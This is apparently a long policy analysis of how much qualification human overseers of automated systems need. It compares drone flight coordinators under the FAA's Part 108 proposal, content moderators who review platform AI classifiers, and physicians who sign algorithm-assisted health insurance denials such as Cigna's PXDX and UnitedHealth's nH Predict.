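The FAA's docket lists more than a million comments on the proposal. Ten aviation groups, including associations of private pilots, helicopter operators and crop sprayers, signed the *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The groups asked the FAA to license or certify supervisors, coordinators and maintenance staff, or to define a training standard that every operator must meet.

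The second of these requests is much closer to the FAA's position than the first. Companies would still train their own people, but they would have to teach a required minimum. This would address the Pilot Institute's main worry, that some companies would run minimal programmes and put poorly educated staff in charge of flights. But it would not give the FAA a direct way to remove a bad coordinator from the industry. A company could fire a coordinator for ignoring alarms, and another company could hire them the next week. If coordinators needed a certificate, the FAA could suspend or revoke it, and that would still apply if they changed employers.

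Not all training firms want pilot licences, even though a new exam would presumably bring them customers. Drone U's *Part 108* recommends authorizing organizations instead of certifying each pilot, with credentials for the two roles the FAA proposed. Diana Furchtgott-Roth, in comments published by the Heritage Foundation, defended the proposal's safety more generally, citing its strong margins and redundancy. These reduce how often a coordinator has to act, but they don't determine what the coordinator should know when the backup systems have failed too.

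The unions wanted remote pilots to meet the same training and certification standards as commercial pilots of crewed aircraft. They also suggested a licence that varied with the complexity of the operation. This is easier to defend, because a light drone inspecting a remote pipeline has little in common with an airliner.

The unions' most specific objection was to the amount of supervised experience. The FAA proposed five hours, which trainees could complete on training flights. The unions compared this with the 25 hours that new airline and charter pilots must fly on commercial trips with a check pilot. They wanted a similar number for drones, and the first experience to be on a real commercial flight.

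Neither five hours nor 25 would give trainees much practice at intervening. If a delivery takes 15 minutes and one flight in 1,000 has a problem that needs a person, a trainee who watches one drone at a time would see 20 flights in five hours, with about a 2% chance of meeting such a problem. After 25 hours and 100 flights, the chance would still be under 10%. Training never fully reproduces real work, as the unions say, but most real flights will teach a trainee only what a normal flight looks like. A few hours in a simulator with frequent, unannounced failures would probably prepare trainees better than another 20 hours of successful deliveries.

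### The comparison with airline dispatchers

Airline dispatchers need an FAA certificate even though they don't fly the aircraft. They plan flights from the ground, follow their progress and share legal responsibility for them with the captain. The Pilot Institute noted that dispatchers train for 200 hours at FAA-approved facilities, while the proposal has no standard test for flight coordinators. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Michelle Duquette, a former licensed dispatcher, also wanted more accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions.

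This comparison is a good reply to the FAA's reasoning. The FAA certifies dispatchers even though they don't control an aircraft from inside it, so it evidently also cares about the judgement of people who decide from a desk whether a flight should go ahead. Flight coordinators will make such decisions all day.

The comparison is less useful for deciding how much training coordinators need. A dispatcher may have to plan for fuel, alternate airports and storms on a flight of thousands of miles with hundreds of people on board. A delivery drone makes a short trip with a parcel. But an airliner's pilots can catch a dispatcher's mistake, while a coordinator has only software to do that. The 200 hours of study also don't measure how well dispatchers spot trouble.

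The Pilot Institute wanted coordinators to hold the existing Part 107 certificate, plus a new rating for automated flights beyond visual line of sight, with a published standard and an FAA written exam. It did not ask for 200 hours. The request is fairly modest because Part 107 has no flight test, so coordinators would not have to prove a manual skill they may never use.

### Should coordinators be able to take the controls?

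The FAA calls its planned method of control "simplified user interaction". The coordinator would give the system high-level commands, such as to turn back or land, and the software would determine how to carry them out. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations in which skilled pilots keep direct control.

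The Pilot Institute gave the example of a drone that loses satellite navigation. A person with manual controls might still land it safely, but simplified controls would prevent them from trying. Drone U agreed with the FAA about licences but not about simplified controls, and wanted pilots or supervisors to keep a manual override for degraded conditions.

The FAA addresses this objection mostly through design requirements. Drones must meet reliability standards, and operators need adequate communications coverage and a procedure for losing contact. Manual control also has limits that the objectors understate. Beyond visual line of sight, a supervisor depends on a radio link and usually a camera, so they cannot take over if the link fails. Someone supervising ten drones cannot hand-fly one without neglecting the other nine. People who almost never fly manually also get worse at it, and their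 first attempt in months might come during an emergency.

An override therefore makes sense for a company that flies a few drones with practised pilots, but much less sense for one that runs a large delivery fleet. The Pilot Institute made a related proposal to keep a separate route for low-risk flights that are not fully automated. The FAA's proposal would end the waivers that thousands of businesses rely on for such flights. Under its current plan, the FAA has no good reason to test whether coordinators can fly, but it would have one if it allowed manual control. Commenters who want the override should accept that test.

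Sometimes the most useful intervention requires no flying skill. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing over 50 pounds, hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. AOPA (2025) declined to speculate about the cause, but thought that two crashes into one obstacle suggested a systemic problem. A pilot with manual controls might have saved the first drone if they had been watching its camera at exactly the right moment. Someone could have saved the second without flying it, by learning of the first crash, suspecting that the next drone would make the same mistake, and holding it back. That person would have needed prompt information and the authority to stop a profitable operation on a suspicion.

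### What a coordinator still needs to know

If coordinators cannot fly the aircraft manually, they don't need the hand-eye skills that pilots spend many hours learning. They still have to judge whether a flight is going wrong and which command will make it safer, and some of a pilot's knowledge helps with both.

Weather is the clearest case of a coordinator making a piloting decision without flying the drone. The software may show that the wind is within limits when a coordinator who understands thunderstorms expects strong gusts to arrive before the drone gets back. The coordinator can then recall it early.

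Knowledge of how other people fly also matters, because the proposed drones could miss aircraft that do not broadcast their position. They would have to detect these aircraft only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA says that at least 17,000 aircraft in the United States cannot carry the standard broadcasting equipment because they have no electrical system, and that crop sprayers, seaplanes and other aircraft often fly low. Their pilots are also unlikely to see the drone. A 2017 Embry-Riddle study that AOPA cites modelled a pilot's chance of spotting a small drone near an airport and put it well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists use.

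A coordinator who knows when local farmers spray their fields could delay a delivery route across them. That knowledge helps much less after takeoff, because if a crop-spraying plane doesn't appear on the screen, a coordinator with 5,000 flight hours will miss it as surely as a beginner. The FAA would improve safety more here by giving coordinators better information than by requiring higher qualifications.

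Coordinators also need knowledge of their drone system that no general pilot exam can provide. They have to know what the drone will do when they tell it to return home. It may climb first, fly straight back through the weather that worried them, or lack the battery to get there. A command to land immediately is safe over an empty field but dangerous over a motorway. Responses to these commands differ between models and can change with a software update, so the manufacturer and the company should teach them.

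The FAA therefore has a strong case for not requiring a flight test, but a weak one for dropping the written exam. The exam would cover airspace, weather and the habits of other pilots, which are much the same whichever company a coordinator works for. It would also be a small burden, because many people in the industry have already passed one. Under the proposal, a photographer who films weddings with a two-pound drone would have to pass the FAA's exam, but someone supervising 1,320-pound drones would not. The FAA could fairly reply that the photographer has no approved company, certified flight area or collision-avoidance software to rely on, but coordinators matter most when those protections have failed and they have to rely on their own knowledge.

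A written exam would not be enough by itself, because a person can define wind shear correctly and still freeze when three alarms go off. The company should also have to show that its coordinators notice simulated faults in time and choose a safe command. It should have to show that they leave normal flights alone too, because every unplanned landing creates some risk to people on the ground.

### How many drones one person can watch

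Nilsson explains that under the FAA's proposal, a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, and the FAA would consider plans to fly several drones at once case by case. The FAA did not propose a fixed limit, which would be hard to justify because some drones need help far more often than others.

To see why the limit matters, suppose that each drone needs the coordinator's attention once every two hours on average, for three minutes each time, and that these problems occur independently.

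| Drones per coordinator | Share of time spent on problems | Chance that another drone needs help during a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | about 10% |
| 10 | 25% | about 20% |
| 20 | 50% | about 38% |

With 20 drones, during more than a third of problems, a second drone would need help before the coordinator had finished with the first. A manager might overlook this and add more drones because the coordinator is idle half the time. The delay may be harmless if the second drone can hover safely for ten minutes, but a fixed-wing drone that is low on battery cannot wait that long.

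Real emergencies will also be worse than the table suggests, because problems are often not independent. A storm or a loss of satellite navigation can affect every drone in the area at once. A coordinator with 20 drones then has 20 problems, too many to deal with in turn, however well trained they are. They need a single command that brings the whole fleet down safely, and drones that can follow it without further help. How many drones one person can supervise therefore depends more on the software than on the person's qualifications.

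The FAA could eventually check these limits against experience. Under the proposal, companies would report unplanned landings, losses of control and any damage above $500, and would record each flight's time and assigned staff. An inspector could combine the reports and records to see how many drones a coordinator was watching when something went wrong, and whether the accident rate rises with the number of drones per coordinator.

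## What content moderators need to know

Content moderators decide whether posts on platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X break the platform's rules or the law. They don't need a certificate, as airline dispatchers do, or hold a rank, as military drone pilots do. The platform or its contractor decides who is fit for the work. The right decision can depend on understanding a joke, slang or local politics, so platforms and their critics disagree about how much moderators need to know.

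### From the classifier to the appeal

A classifier, which is software that estimates whether a post breaks a rule, usually makes the first check. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes what happens next on that platform. X lets models that have been accurate in the past act on some of the posts they flag without waiting for a person. Other posts go to front-line moderators, who also handle reports from users. They check each post against X's own rules and, if X has no reason to remove it worldwide, against local law. They can ask for a second or third opinion on a doubtful case, or pass it to policy and legal specialists who have more training or know the right language. X's in-house lawyers advise on cases the specialists cannot settle.

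Many front-line moderators work for contractors. X uses both its own employees and outside vendors. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, once had about 15,000 content reviewers, only some of them full-time employees. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta has also sent work to a contractor in Kenya to save money. Meta's specialists are internal teams of policy and subject experts.

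This arrangement lets a few specialists serve thousands of front-line staff, but it relies on those staff noticing when they don't understand a post. A moderator who misses an allusion has no reason to escalate the post.

Users can appeal to the platform, and in the EU they can then take the dispute to a certified outside body. Meta also refers a few hard cases to an outside board it set up, and the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

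### What EU law requires of the staff

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to decide users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" (Article 20(6)). Platforms cannot leave these decisions entirely to software.

Article 20(6) does not cover the original decision, so a platform can let software remove a post and involve a qualified person only if the user complains. The Act doesn't define "appropriately qualified" or specify whether supervisors must read every complaint. Someone who watches totals on a dashboard while software proposes thousands of answers might count as a supervisor, but would catch few individual mistakes.

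Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. The article sets no minimum, so a platform with no Estonian-speaking moderators can comply by reporting that it has none. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, finds the same pattern across recent EU rules, which in effect require human oversight but rarely state that a person must supply context.

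Disclosure can still lead to pressure from regulators. The European Commission formally demanded details and internal documents from X after one of the company's reports showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% and covered fewer EU languages, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*.

The information about qualifications is less useful. Under the heading "Content Moderation Team Qualifications", X published a table of how long people had been in their current role. Of these, 422 had less than a year and 47 had seven years or more. The rows add up to 1,329 people, although X put the whole team at 1,275. X also wrote that it hires people with backgrounds in law, psychology, cultural studies and other fields, but did not say how many.

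Time in a role is weak evidence of skill, because a moderator can misread the same idiom for five years if nobody who understands it checks the work. A more useful measure would be how often an expert agrees with the moderators' decisions in each language. X already audits its moderators and keeps quality scores, so it could publish a similar measure.

### How many moderators read each language

In 2023, X disclosed that one person on its moderation team of 2,294 spoke Dutch, according to DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). A later X report covers 1,275 moderators and lists no Dutch speakers. English was the primary language of 1,117 of those moderators. The report covers April to September of a year before the EU introduced a standard format in July 2025.

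These counts mean little without the number of posts in each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compares the two. The researchers averaged the moderator counts that six platforms disclosed between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, assuming zero moderators for any EU language a platform left out. They estimated post volume from 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. They used software to identify the languages and adjusted its results using labels from native speakers.

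For the same amount of content, YouTube had on average 55% as many moderators for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as for English, and X had 7.5% as many. X had about the same number of moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many posts in Italian. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* adds that 16 million of X's EU users, or 14%, had no moderator for their national language.

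The level of English staffing is only a basis for comparison. X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English, but the researchers point out that this ratio doesn't show whether 27 is enough. A platform could also close the gap between languages by cutting English-speaking moderators. The right number depends on how many posts in each language need human review, and platforms do not have to publish that figure.

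A platform can also officially cover a language without having enough moderators who speak it. *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), a Danish government study by the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and the two shared one Maltese speaker. Someone who works 40 hours a week is off duty for about three-quarters of the week, and this moderator had no Maltese-speaking colleague to ask for a second opinion.

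The standard format has not made the figures much easier to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audited the first reports to use the format, which cover the second half of 2025. Platforms may count a bilingual moderator twice. X reported more English-speaking moderators than its total number of moderators. Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle posts from outside the EU, so EU users get only part of their time.

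YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators and did not explain the term. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, notes in its review of platform reports that YouTube uses the term for people who review wordless content, such as images. The category makes sense for a nude photograph, but less so for a flag or hand gesture that is harmless in one country and a threat in another.

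### The Pakistani parliament speech

Moderators who know the language can still disagree. Meta set up the Oversight Board as an outside body for hard cases. The board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes a case in which two of Meta's front-line moderators reached opposite conclusions.

On 16 May 2023 a small Pakistani news outlet posted a video on Facebook of a politician from Balochistan province giving a speech in Urdu in parliament. A week earlier, the arrest of the former prime minister, Imran Khan, had set off protests that turned violent. The politician described an ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile flooding. He added that conditions in Pakistan would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged" (Meta, *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech*, 2024). He included himself among those to blame.

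Meta's software flagged the post 45 times between June and September, and front-line moderators reviewed two of those reports. The first moderator found no violation, but the second decided that the post broke Meta's rule against inciting violence. The outlet's account was in cross-check, a programme that gives some accounts an extra review, so the post stayed up while the case went to Meta's policy and subject experts. They allowed the post, and Meta then referred the case to the Board, which agreed with the experts in April 2024.

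The Board relied mainly on an exception in Meta's rules that let people share a threat to inform others about it. A news outlet had posted the speech, the video included the politician's wider argument, and the caption reported the strong reaction in parliament without endorsing what he said. The exception would have protected the post even if he had meant the threat literally. But in May 2023 it appeared only in Meta's internal guidance, so an outside expert on Pakistani politics would not have found it in the published rules.

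The Board also relied on experts on the language and culture, who explained that Pakistani politicians often use provocative language to draw attention to a problem. It concluded that the talk of hanging was a metaphor. The Board acknowledged that front-line moderators may find it hard to tell metaphorical from literal language, and saw the exception for news reports as extra protection against their mistakes.

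So a moderator who knew the exception and could read the Urdu caption could have reached the right answer without knowing much about Balochistan. The Board's account does not explain why one moderator found a violation. That moderator may have judged the politician's words and overlooked why the outlet had shared them.

Local experts also disagreed with one another. Writing for a Pakistani digital rights group, Khan (2024) argued in *Digital Rights Foundation Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR* that Meta should have taken the video down. She also wrote that opposition to the state should not justify removing a post, so her group was hardly defending the government. People who know a country well can still disagree about how much risk to accept from violent rhetoric.

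The extra review mattered too. If an ordinary user had posted the video, the second moderator's decision would probably have removed it.

In another Pakistani case, several moderators missed a violation in a post about a person accused of blasphemy, although Meta's internal guidance explicitly protected people accused of it. Meta's experts saw the post only after it had apparently gone viral, and the Oversight Board called for more tailored training. In an Indian case, two moderators wrongly judged that an Urdu newspaper's report about the Taliban broke the rules. The post went into a queue for correcting such mistakes, but Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu speakers to the queue, and none of them reviewed the post. Meta restored it only after the Oversight Board selected the case.

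### Applying rules or exercising judgement

On one view, moderation means applying written rules, and a company can teach it in weeks. X trains new moderators this way, with classes, supervised work on live cases, and then regular audits of how well they apply the rules. The advantages are that users who post the same thing should get the same answer, and that a company can retrain everyone when a rule changes. The Pakistani parliament case gives this view some support, because a written exception was enough to decide it.

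On the other view, moderators are skilled workers who need local, legal or subject knowledge. Nobody can judge whether a post is a "credible threat" without knowing how people normally talk in the place it comes from. A Meta employee quoted by Harrison Dupré called human reviewers "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions". People who take this view often also want better pay and conditions for moderators. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of automated moderation in languages with little training data, suggests that local labour groups should work with an international union alliance of moderators to get moderators fair treatment.

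Working conditions also affect the quality of review. *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation* (Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, 2026) describes a moderator in Barcelona who had panic attacks, avoided situations and woke at night. In 2024, a court accepted that the work had caused this trauma. Someone in that state may lack the self-control that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for oversight, even if they know the subject well. Moderators often have to sign confidentiality agreements, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn how they work.

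Little direct evidence shows which kind of moderator makes fewer mistakes. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports a survey that showed people objectionable and neutral posts, in Mandarin or in English translation, and asked whether the posts broke Facebook's guidelines. English speakers who read the translations judged the harm differently from native Mandarin speakers. This suggests that translation loses something a moderator needs, but it doesn't show which group applied the guidelines correctly. The participants also lacked a moderator's training.

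CDT (2025), a study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, examined content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua over 18 months. Its researchers interviewed moderators, company staff and others, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. These methods can reveal problems that don't appear in a staffing table, such as a listed Arabic speaker who can't follow Maghrebi dialects, but they cannot measure how often moderators make wrong decisions.

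After the Taliban case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to measure how accurately its reviewers applied the exception for news reporting and to find out why they made errors. Meta could extend this by giving the same posts to moderators trained only in the rules and to others who also have local knowledge, then counting the violations each group missed and the posts each wrongly removed. A panel of experts would supply the correct answers. Where the panel disagreed, as local experts did over the parliament speech, Meta should report the results separately, because there would be no agreed answer to score against.

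Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to match moderators' training to the kind of posts they review. A company can teach people to recognise spam in weeks, but teaching them Urdu takes longer. As software takes over the easy posts, a larger share of those left for people will need judgement.

### Who is left to check the AI

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024). Two years later it had 3,738, about 41% fewer, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). It had added 64 in the previous six months but was still cutting safety staff elsewhere. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) lists cuts in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia as well as Europe. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes cuts by both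 companies in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving to other places. By November, dismissed TikTok moderators were fighting back, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review, according to Social Media Today. If a user appeals one of those removals, the "appropriately qualified" person who supervises the complaint under Article 20(6) may be the first human to consider the post.

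Meta is also shifting content review from people to AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI already did half of the company's content review. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said that the AI missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left alone. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

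Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose human moderators make 100 mistakes, 90 in major languages and 10 in smaller ones. An AI that makes 20% fewer in the major languages and 50% more in the smaller ones would make 72 mistakes in the major languages and 15 in the smaller ones, or 87 in total. That is 13% fewer overall, but users of the smaller languages are worse off. Meta could settle the question by publishing how the AI and human moderators compare in each language.

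Automation also has a humane purpose, since it spares people from looking at the worst material all day. The need to check it remains, and the platforms' own figures show why. Trujillo and colleagues collected these for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
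| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flags. Facebook can report accuracy of 100% (presumably rounded) while missing almost half of all violations, because most posts are harmless. If one post in 10,000 breaks a rule, software that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may be measuring something different. *Think Outside the Data* recommends that regulators require both precision and recall, and that platforms publish results for neglected languages.

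Moderators who review only flagged posts can correct wrong removals, but they never see the violations the software missed. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the posts it left alone, which takes much longer. To estimate a 5% error rate among removals in one language to within two percentage points, an auditor would need about 460 randomly chosen cases. At two minutes each, that is about 15 hours of work. If one unflagged post in 1,000 breaks a rule, the auditor would have to read 100,000 unflagged posts to find about 100 violations. At 20 seconds a post, that would take 14 weeks of full-time work.

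Both audits need someone who reads the language well. A platform with no Estonian speakers could hire one for two days to audit its removals, so cost is a poor reason to skip that audit.

X has people check a sample of a new system's results before launch. After launch, X watches for sudden changes, including changes in how often users' complaints succeed. That success rate is a useful warning only if the people who decide complaints can recognise a mistake. If they read Estonian badly, for example, they will reject good complaints along with bad ones, and the low success rate will make the software look accurate.

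## Requiring a doctor to approve AI-assisted insurance denials

Online platforms choose their own reviewers, but many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The required credential is therefore clear, and most of the dispute is about what the doctor has to do before signing the denial.

In utilization review, an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary. It can do this before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a hospital or nursing home, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. Medical directors are the doctors who make or approve denials for the insurer. Utilization review is partly meant to save money. UnitedHealth Group, in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), notes that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs in this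 way. Under that programme, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per person to provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65.

Insurers use some algorithms to compare a bill with a list of accepted treatments and others to predict how long a patient will need care. They also use software to approve simple requests or to flag requests they are likely to deny.

### What California's law added

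California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, to deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

*SB 1120* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, explains that state law already barred anyone without the required credential from issuing these denials. An insurer that let software reject care by itself would have broken the law even before the bill.

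The new provisions require an insurer to make sure that its software tool considers the patient's own medical history and circumstances, does not discriminate, and does not "supplant" the decisions of health care providers. The tool must also be open to inspection, and the insurer must describe its use and oversight in written policies and periodically review the tool's results. These duties apply to any algorithm or other software tool used for utilization review, so an insurer cannot avoid them by arguing that a simple program isn't AI.

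SB 1120 also requires the human reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. This does more to make the review substantive than requiring a licence does, because a doctor has to look at a patient's history to consider it. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to publish how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation. State inspectors could ask for that figure and a sample of the cases when they examine the tool. The state can already fine insurers that break its utilization review rules.

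### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Company documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

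Besides the 1.2-second average, one medical director's caseload is also evidence of speed. This doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would have left about ten seconds for each claim even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that a denial did not deprive anyone of care because the review took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX claims. He defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

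Muney's defence would work if the denials required no medical judgement, but they did. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, automatically stop payment on wrongly coded bills, but they do not automatically reject bills on medical grounds. Cigna told patients that their care was not medically necessary, a judgement that depends on the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received such a letter about a $350 blood test that had confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D.

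When a review is too short for anyone to have read the file, its length is good evidence that the doctor reviewed the case in name only. A longer review is much weaker evidence of a sound decision. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor apparently consulted his records but still made a poor decision. The doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor finally ruled for van Terheyden seven months after the test.

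Cigna also had a financial reason not to review these claims properly. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, which it estimated would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing each claim the ordinary way would have cost more than that. If regulators had insisted on real reviews, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying for the test instead of hiring more doctors. For cheap tests, a rule that requires substantive review may therefore work mainly by making denials unprofitable.

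Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The judge later rejected some of their claims but let them amend the complaint, Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, and that Cigna reply in January 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

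### How far staff could depart from nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is harder to judge, because UnitedHealth's reviewers had patients' records and the company says they used them. In 2020 UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several Medicare Advantage insurers. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients to predict, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

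On paper, UnitedHealth Group's arrangement would satisfy a strict licensing rule. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who receive 8 to 12 weeks of training when they join. UnitedHealth says that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use its predictions to plan discharges and to help choose when to review a stay.

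Even this limited use gives the algorithm some influence. A patient whose first review comes on day 16 can lose coverage on day 17, while a patient with the same injuries whose first review comes on day 25 stays covered for at least another week.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described a case in which the prediction had a stronger influence, in stories reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, entered a Wisconsin nursing home in 2019. nH Predict estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or use the bathroom alone. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the estimate while asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision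 "at best, speculative". The case shows a licensed physician using the prediction as a reason to end coverage, but it doesn't establish what happened to UnitedHealth's own members, because Walter's insurer was a different NaviHealth client.

STAT also found that NaviHealth set targets for its staff to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The same article reports that when employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The Online Journalism Awards' entry for the series, *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% figure as an overall target and says that employees who did not follow the projections closely risked losing their jobs.

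An overall target is less rigid than a limit on each patient's stay, but it can still leave very little room for judgement. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The total is 400 days, so a 3% target allows 12 extra days and a 1% target allows 4. If one patient develops an infection and needs another week, that would use more than half of the 12 days. It would exceed the 4 days unless another patient went home early. The coordinator may know that the prediction is wrong for this patient and have the formal power to approve the week, but get a worse performance review for doing so.

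Sterz and colleagues would see this as a case of conflicting intentions, since the coordinator has to look after the patient and also meet the target. A medical licence does not remove the conflict, and giving a doctor the final decision does not remove it either if the coordinator has already gathered the evidence and chosen the review date with the target in mind.

Patients' families filed the UnitedHealth lawsuit in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. The surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court must therefore decide whether the company kept its contract, not whether the patients should have received more care.

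What counts as a physician making a decision could matter a great deal. UnitedHealth wanted to focus first on whether it had used nH Predict "in place of" physicians, but in March 2026 the court took a broader view of the evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The company must also disclose what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool, but not the source code. Unlike a list of the doctors' licences, these documents should help the court find out whether doctors could disagree with the prediction without being punished.

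The case was still at the evidence stage in the autumn. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Potter (2026) notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Humana, another NaviHealth client, faces a class action on nearly identical facts.

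### Licence, specialty, records and incentives

Other American rules also require a qualified person to make the denial, but their other requirements vary. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Insurers would find it hard to defend signing denials in batches under that wording.

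In January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot brought AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, in six states. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization before. Technology companies screen requests for services such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy, and they earn a share of the spending they prevent. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's rules.

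| Rule | Licence | Matching specialty | Individual review | Independence from incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Required | Competence in the clinical issues | Required | Adds no limits on reviewers' targets or pay |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Required | Not required | Required for each denial | Requires independent judgement, but does not address targets |
| Medicare Advantage | Physician or other suitable professional | Expertise suited to the service | Required | Outside review on appeal |
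| WISeR | Required for refusals | Relevant clinical expertise | A clinician decides each refusal | Companies earn more by averting spending |

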